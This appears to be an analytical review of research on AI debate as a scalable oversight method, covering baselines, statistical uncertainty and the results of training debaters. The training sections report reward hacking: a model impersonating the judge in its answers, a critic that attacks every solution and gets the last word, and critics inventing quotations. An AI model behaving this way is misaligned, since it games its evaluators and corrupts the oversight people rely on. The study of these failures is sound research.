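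After trial runs, Elasky and colleagues also dropped mathematics problems marked only by the final answer, because the mark did not always match the quality of the reasoning. In one trial, a critic accepted a wrong answer after checking the arithmetic but not the interpretation of the question. In another, the final answer was right but the critic had accepted an unproved step. These are reasonable grounds for exclusion, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the mathematics debates, so readers can't tell whether debate helped on these problems.

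### The exchange over the abstract

In an online discussion, one critic argued that the 2024 paper's abstract overstated the result with its claim that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions. The critic wanted that sentence to specify that the result came from one dataset, with debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges. The critic thought the experimental choices were probably reasonable, but that readers should conclude that the team had found a case where debate works well. In the critic's view, this is weaker evidence than choosing an interesting task and then finding that debate works on it. The critic also asked for the negative results to appear in the body of the paper, apparently without having seen them in the appendix.

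Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, agreed that QuALITY was a narrow test and promised to add caveats to the abstract. The abstract now names QuALITY in the disputed sentence and explains that the judges lack information but are otherwise as capable as the debaters. The results on the ten benchmarks are still in the appendix.

The team had spent only a few weeks on the other tasks and had trained no models, so, according to the reply, it did not consider the negative results strong evidence against debate. When the judge already does well alone, a transcript may mostly add noise, and when the judge does badly, debaters built on the same model lack the knowledge to help. Valentine proposed a future test with a GPT-4 judge, much stronger debaters and no hidden information. If debate did not help on tasks where the stronger model did far better alone, that would count against debate.

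The critic was right about how far the result generalises. Ten earlier attempts had mostly failed, and the paper reports this in an appendix, which is better than omitting it, but a reader who stops at the abstract will not learn of it. The team also left a favourable result out of the paper. When GPT-4 judged the human debates from the 2023 study, its accuracy was higher than in consultancy.

### Uncertainty beyond the error bars

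The interval reported for a gain usually reflects only the uncertainty from which questions were sampled, and treats the task, models, format and prompts as fixed. Changing the prompt can move the result outside that interval. For the smaller Qwen judge, the interval was 10.5 to 17.8 points with one prompt and 4.5 to 10.3 with the other, so the two do not overlap.

The 14.0-point lead has a standard error of about 1.9 points, while the leads under the two prompts have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If other reasonable prompts vary as much, the standard error for a newly written prompt is roughly √(1.9² + 4.7²), or about 5.1 points, and the margin of error grows from about 4 points to about 10 (all calculated). Two prompts give a very poor estimate of how much the lead varies between prompts, but adding more coding problems would not reduce that variation.

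Choosing the prompt with the best result biases the estimated gain upward. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, each on a separate set of 300 questions, and accuracy is around 75% under both debate and consultancy. Each measured gain from debate over consultancy then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the largest of the ten will exceed the true gain by about 5.4 points on average (calculated). A team can introduce this bias without dishonesty, just by keeping the prompt that seemed to work best.

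Testing the chosen prompt on held-out questions that played no part in the choice removes this exaggeration. Khan and colleagues ran their tournaments and compared debater prompts on 291 questions, then measured AI judges' accuracy on 400 others. They also kept 47 questions for the final human trial. Using separate questions and tuning for win rate make it unlikely that their results simply reflect prompts fitted to particular questions.

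Testing on held-out questions cannot correct for a choice that affects those questions too. QuALITY questions all concern similar stories and passed the same filters. If QuALITY suits debate unusually well, the gain will also appear on new QuALITY questions, but it will still be a poor predictor of results on other tasks. The same applies to a prompt that weakens the consultancy baseline.

Multiple comparisons within a paper raise a related problem. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons and correct for them only within groups. The three positive results survive a correction for the five main comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all 30 would require a p-value below 0.0017 (0.05/30), and the lead with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, at p = 0.003, would not meet it. That standard is harsh because many of the 30 comparisons test the same effect in slightly different ways.

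### Reporting robustness to prompts

A convincing robustness check uses several judge prompts written before anyone sees the results. Five would be a reasonable minimum. Some should come from people trying to make consultancy perform as well as possible, because a weak prompt for this baseline can create a large gain for debate. Every protocol should run with every prompt.

A study should report each score, the average gain and the spread across prompts. If prompts vary as much as in the calculation above, averaging over five would reduce the margin of error from about 10 points to about 5.5 (calculated). Judge prompts are easy to test because researchers can reuse the transcripts, as Elasky's team did. New debater prompts require new debates, so a study may only be able to test two or three.

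Experiments should report results separately for each judge model. One edit raised the Qwen judge's consultancy score by 8 points but lowered the gpt-oss judge's by 2. Averaging the two changes would give a 3-point gain, which neither judge showed.

It would help readers interpret the scores if papers also reported how often the side defending the wrong answer conceded, how many verdicts the software could not read, and how accurate the judge was with the correct answer in each position. Researchers should list every task they tried, with its results and, if they dropped it, the reason.

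## Results on other tasks and against stronger baselines

With AI judges, debate has beaten ordinary consultancy on questions about mathematics, logic and science as well as stories. Its lead often shrinks or disappears against a baseline that doesn't force an adviser to mislead the judge. Some teams have trained models to win debates, which is closer to what debate's inventors proposed. Some of the trained debaters learned to exploit the judge.

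### What each baseline measures

According to *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper by Sudhir and colleagues criticised ordinary consultancy as a baseline and proposed measuring how much more a protocol rewards telling the truth than deceiving.

As originally proposed, open consultancy lets an untrusted consultant choose which answer to defend, and developers train it only to convince the judge. If the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, a consultant that tries to win will argue for the correct answer, even if it is inclined to deceive. If the wrong answer is easier to defend, both open and ordinary consultancy fail.

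One debate researcher replied that how convincing an argument is depends on whether anyone answers it. A judge who sees the proofs separately might accept both one that √3 is rational and one that it is irrational, but in a debate the judge would have to choose between them. Another researcher liked the idea but thought the fair comparison was with open debate, where a debater also chooses its side.

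Experiments so far have used a weaker consultancy baseline than the one proposed. As *Confirmation bias* points out, the consultant argues for the answer it believes but has not been trained to persuade, and the proposal describes such training as important for a strong baseline.

The next table shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It assumes that judges are right 80% of the time after a debate and 60% when answering directly. With a single consultant, judges are right 85% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 40% when it argues for the wrong one. When the consultant can choose which answer to argue for, it picks the right one 88% of the time. All of these figures are hypothetical except the 88%, which comes from a real experiment.

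| Baseline | Accuracy (calculated) | Debate's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% | 20 points |
| Consultancy | 62.5%, the average of 85% and 40% | 17.5 points |
| Open consultancy | 79.6%, or 0.88 × 85% + 0.12 × 40% | 0.4 points |
| Always trusting the consultant | 88% | −8 points |

Always trusting the consultant gives the highest accuracy here, but it would be useless for training because every answer would earn full reward. It would also fail completely if a model deliberately chose wrong answers. A protocol can therefore be worth using even if it is less accurate on average than blind trust, as long as it catches more of the model's mistakes. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people consulted a GPT-4 model that was right on 75% of the questions. Reading arguments for both answers first made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall.

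Double consultancy gives the judge a case for each answer, but the two consultants don't respond to each other. This separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* introduced this baseline, which was the strongest one the researchers tried.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and consultant. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all three types of task, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference on the image task was significant. The main text reports that it was, while an appendix lists that task as an exception to the low p-values.

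The comparison with direct answering depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Article hidden (3 tasks) | Nothing hidden, text (5 tasks) | Nothing hidden, images (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

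The researchers consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges on the text tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemma 7B is probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 is the same model as the debaters. They conclude that debate has little or no advantage over direct answering on these tasks. GPT-3.5's result (p = 0.037) is not significant after a Holm correction for the four judges, because at least one other p-value is larger, which makes its threshold 0.025 or lower (calculated).

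To compute confidence intervals, the team averaged each question's results over both answer orders, then treated questions as independent. The averaging avoids counting the same question twice. But the intervals pool all tasks of one type, so they describe the average over these five text tasks and would be too narrow for predicting the result on a sixth.

With 640 questions and accuracy near 75%, the study had 80% power to detect a difference of about 7 points between two protocols. With the 128 image questions, the difference had to be about 15 points. Both figures are calculated and ignore the extra precision from using the same questions for both protocols. The study could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points over direct answering.

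The team also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a reasoning error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In 6 of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous. At least on the logic task, then, the judge failed to use the information it needed from the debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates, and suggest training the judges. Among newer judges, only one of the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested improved significantly after a debate.

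### When the adviser can choose

Kenton and colleagues took their open consultancy results from existing consultancy sessions, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model would have chosen. That answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Debate's consistent lead over consultancy therefore depended on forcing consultants to defend answers they would not have chosen.

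The averages combine two opposite effects, and the distinction matters for training. When the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in open debate than in open consultancy. When it had chosen correctly, they were somewhat less likely to agree with it in open debate. An opponent makes judges more sceptical of the model's answer whether it is right or wrong, which lowers their accuracy when it is right. Since the model is usually right, open debate would help more if the model were wrong more often.

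The first published version of this comparison contained a bug. After a reader pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant, the team checked its code and found that it had selected transcripts using the weak judge's own answer instead of the consultant's. Fixing the bug raised accuracy under open consultancy, so the original figures had been too favourable to debate.

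Small replications can't reliably detect differences of this size. One forum user reran the 2024 QuALITY experiment with GPT-4 Turbo on 40 questions. If judges are right about 75% of the time, the margin of error on 40 answers is plus or minus 13 percentage points, and a test of that size would detect a true improvement from 75% to 85% only about one time in five (both figures are calculated). It could confirm that debate is far better than guessing, but could not show whether debate is better or worse than a good baseline.

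### Proposer-critic debate on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline in May 2026. The critic in their debates can agree with the proposer, which makes the format less adversarial than earlier protocols. One researcher who had worked on those protocols said it sounded more like a scaffolded grader than a debate.

The team tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. It compared protocols with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of questions and recalculates the difference between two protocols on that sample. One protocol's lead over another is given in macro-F1 points.

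| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved alone: debater, judge | Debate's lead over open consultancy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | < 0.001 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 0.93 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | < 0.01 |
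| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | < 0.01 |

All three gains remain significant after Holm correction, although simplifying the judge's prompt halved the first one. In those three pairings, the judge approved a share of wrong solutions that was 7 to 10 points lower with debate, and rejected roughly the same share of correct ones. Reducing mistaken approvals is more useful for training than reducing mistaken rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning.

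The two null results are more informative than most in this field because their intervals exclude gains of more than about 3 points. Debate's lead in balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions) was 1.1 points for the gpt-oss pair, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.1, and −0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair, with an interval from −3.9 to 2.4.

A single critique did as well as a full exchange. In the three pairings with gains, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. The 2024 studies also found little benefit from extra rounds, but their judges heard two opposing debaters even in the first round, whereas here the benefit comes from adding one independent reviewer.

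The critic's extra computation does not seem to explain the gains. When the team added a second consultant that generated its own solution, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair (p = 0.24) and fell by 5.6 for the smaller one (p = 0.003), apparently relative to ordinary open consultancy. But this double consultancy matches debate only in the amount of computation. It does not guarantee the judge a case for each answer, so it is a weaker test of debate than the 2024 version. The team had not yet run it on the logic puzzles.

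### Does the critic's advantage explain the split?

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by what they call a usable advantage. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The three pairings with gains met both conditions. In the other two, critics were not meaningfully better than judges, and judges checked less often once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge's checking rate fell from 67–82% in the two forms of consultancy to 16–31% in the two forms of debate.

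Five pairings are very few for testing an explanation. There are ten ways to choose three pairings from five, so a measure unrelated to debate would still rank the three successful pairings highest 10% of the time. The team considers at least four measures: the judge's ability, how much better models are at checking than solving, the critic's advantage, and the judge's rate of checking. If all four were irrelevant and independent, at least one would fit perfectly 34% of the time (all figures calculated). The team calls its explanation a hypothesis and warns that it cannot separate the critic's advantage from general capability.

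The first condition is also nearly true by arithmetic. Judges in the successful pairings scored about as well as their critics. If a judge copies the critic, debate's lead over the unaided judge must be about the same as the critic's. The measure is therefore useful for predicting when a critic will help, but it provides little evidence about whether argument helps the judge find the truth.

A later analysis weakens the second condition. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured how judges did when the critic was right and when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. In code debates, the same judge had a checking rate of about 98% on its correct verdicts. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains part of the drop. But the team concludes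 that the judge is probably rubber-stamping much of the time, in which case a deceptive critic could do great damage.

### Three more results from mathematics

The June update also added mathematics, bringing the total to eight combinations of task and model pair, and the team reports gains in five of them. The next table compares debate with open consultancy and with a judge that sees only the question and the proposed solution. The second baseline is the closest these experiments come to direct answering. The macro-F1 differences are calculated from the published scores.

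| Task | Judge | Lead over open consultancy, macro-F1 | Lead over solution alone, macro-F1 | Lead over open consultancy, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 18.7 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | −0.4 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | −5.0 | 1.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.1 | 17.2 | 7.6 |
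| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In mathematics, most of debate's lead over consultancy comes from the harm consultancy does. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.535 when the proposer defended its solution at length, which accounts for 10.6 points of debate's 15.5-point lead (calculated). For gpt-oss-20B, debate beat open consultancy but did no better than showing the judge only the solution, which takes less compute.

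The choice of metric matters almost as much. One researcher objected that macro-F1 favours judges that approve and reject about equally often, and that consultancy makes judges approve too much. If half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random, both have an accuracy of 50%, but a judge that approves half of the solutions has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% has 0.40 (calculated).

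In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that random judges with the approval rates observed on the coding problems would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. The difference in approval rates therefore explains only about 1 point of the larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain. The team also published plain accuracies, and by that measure all five gains remain significant but are often smaller. In mathematics, the larger Qwen pair's gain is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but 2.5 points in accuracy, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.1.

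### What happens when debaters train to win

Early evidence on training debaters comes from QuALITY experiments that Ansh Radhakrishnan described in a 2023 Anthropic progress update. Among later papers, Kenton and colleagues call the results promising, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* says that training the debaters gave no significant gain. Both descriptions could be fair, because the promising results also included debates without training and a trained judge. Radhakrishnan warned that the text was several months old and probably partly outdated, so the update is weak evidence about training alone.

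The second of these papers reports a clearer result. AI judges became more accurate as models trained on debates between copies of the same model got better at winning. Training consultants to persuade produced no such relationship. This supports the central prediction about debate, but only in a design where debaters were assigned their answers and the judge could not see the text.

In 2026, two teams trained models that write their own solutions to mathematics problems. The main outcome therefore changes from judge accuracy to whether the trained model solves more problems.

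The first team used Qwen3-30B debaters and a much weaker Llama 8B judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, and in both versions of debate it ended up between the accuracy reached with consultancy and with training on the true answers. But in the longer version, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then condemned the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting many correct solutions.

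These results come from one random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. The team makes no claim about which method is better. The critic's behaviour is more convincing evidence than the order of the accuracy curves, because it appeared with both judges the team tried and follows from the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and always gave it the last word.

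### Reward hacking with and without a critic

The second team, at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate makes a judge harder to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares a model trained on a judge's approval with one trained to play both proposer and critic. During training, the model became stronger than the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Without a critic, the model learned to cheat by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or the other player. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour did not become common, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Such a large change in behaviour is unlikely to be noise.

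The difference in peak accuracy is much less certain. The peak was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but warned that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. If the effective sample were a quarter as large, the probability would be about 93% (calculated).

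Results also vary between training runs, and the team had only four runs with debate and three without. Even if every debate run had beaten every run without debate, the lowest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test would have been 0.057 (calculated). The debate runs are also not exact repeats, because three used different word limits for the critic and the fourth used a different prompt. The figure for training on the true answers comes from a single run, so the 45% is uncertain too.

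The two methods also differed in how fast they trained. For stability, debate used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training could delay cheating even without a critic. The three runs without debate differed only in random seed, so they don't test this explanation. A single-player run at the lower rate, continued until the proposer had received the same amount of training as in debate, would test it.

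Without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. Instructions to be honest did not help. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack and nitpick, as did critics told to attack.

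### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training. It generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then used the judge's scores to work out which of these the players would select if they were trying harder to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the arguments. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, but selection made them more accurate when a critic was added.

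Choosing more persuasive critiques had no measurable benefit. This seems to contradict the DeepMind team's preliminary finding that an untrained critic did no better than no critic. But Arcadia's main experiment covers only 28 problems. The group generated more than 50,000 texts per problem, which gives a precise result for each problem but not an estimate of how much the result would vary across new ones. When the group resampled the problems, its intervals were too wide to tell whether a better critic helps.

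Training can find a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, while selecting among 50 solutions finds only what works on one problem. An untrained critic could not adapt to such a trick, so it might be enough early in training but fail later.

### From judge accuracy to training results

Judge accuracy without training poorly predicts the effect of training, partly because a judge that is wrong most of the time can still provide a useful training signal. In the experiment with the Llama judge, the training algorithm compared several attempts at the same problem and rewarded the ones with better ratings. A harsh judge lowers every rating but leaves their order unchanged, so the same attempts are rewarded.

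Suppose 80% of solutions are correct. A lenient judge that approves 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones has an accuracy of 82%. A harsh judge that approves 20% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones has an accuracy of 36%. With both judges, correct solutions still earn more reward on average, by 40 and 18 points respectively (accuracies and reward gaps are calculated, not reported results). This may be why the proposer kept improving even as the critic misled the judge.

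Conversely, a judge that does well on ordinary solutions may have a weakness that appears only after a model has learned to exploit it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that a few judging errors can cause a large error in what a model learns, and show that adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in another trained version of debate, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

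Some findings from untrained debates also change under training. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals when judges assessed fixed solutions. In the DeepMind experiments, a rebuttal round made no difference with the standard judge, but with a deliberately weakened judge it kept verdicts more reliable and raised the model's accuracy. Rebuttals may matter most once critics have learned to mislead the judge. The critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations, and only the proposer had a reason to expose them.

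Tests without training are still useful for ruling out bad designs. If a judge can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones at the start, its rewards give a model little to learn from. But these tests can't show whether a good design will keep working over thousands of training steps.

### Which differences could be noise

The contrast between hidden and visible text is probably real. Kenton and colleagues found it using the same debaters and format in both conditions, and Khan and colleagues' early failures, in experiments where no text was hidden, fit the same pattern.

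Sampling noise in the debates cannot explain why the baselines disagree in the mathematics results, because both comparisons use the same debate scores. On coding problems, the gap between the successful and unsuccessful pairs is also too large to be due to chance. Debate's lead in balanced accuracy was 14.3 points for the larger Qwen pair and 1.1 for the gpt-oss pair, a difference of about 6.5 standard errors (calculated). The simpler prompt reduced the gap but did not remove it. The cause of the gap is much less certain, since these models differ in many ways besides the critic's advantage.

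By contrast, the 2024 results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 on text tasks with nothing hidden are compatible with the same true gain, so they don't show that debate works for one judge and not the other. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, p-values of 0.037 and 0.1 in the same direction imply a p-value of about 0.75 for the difference (calculated). The 2-point difference in peak accuracy at DeepMind and the order of the curves in the single-seed experiment could also change with a few more training runs.
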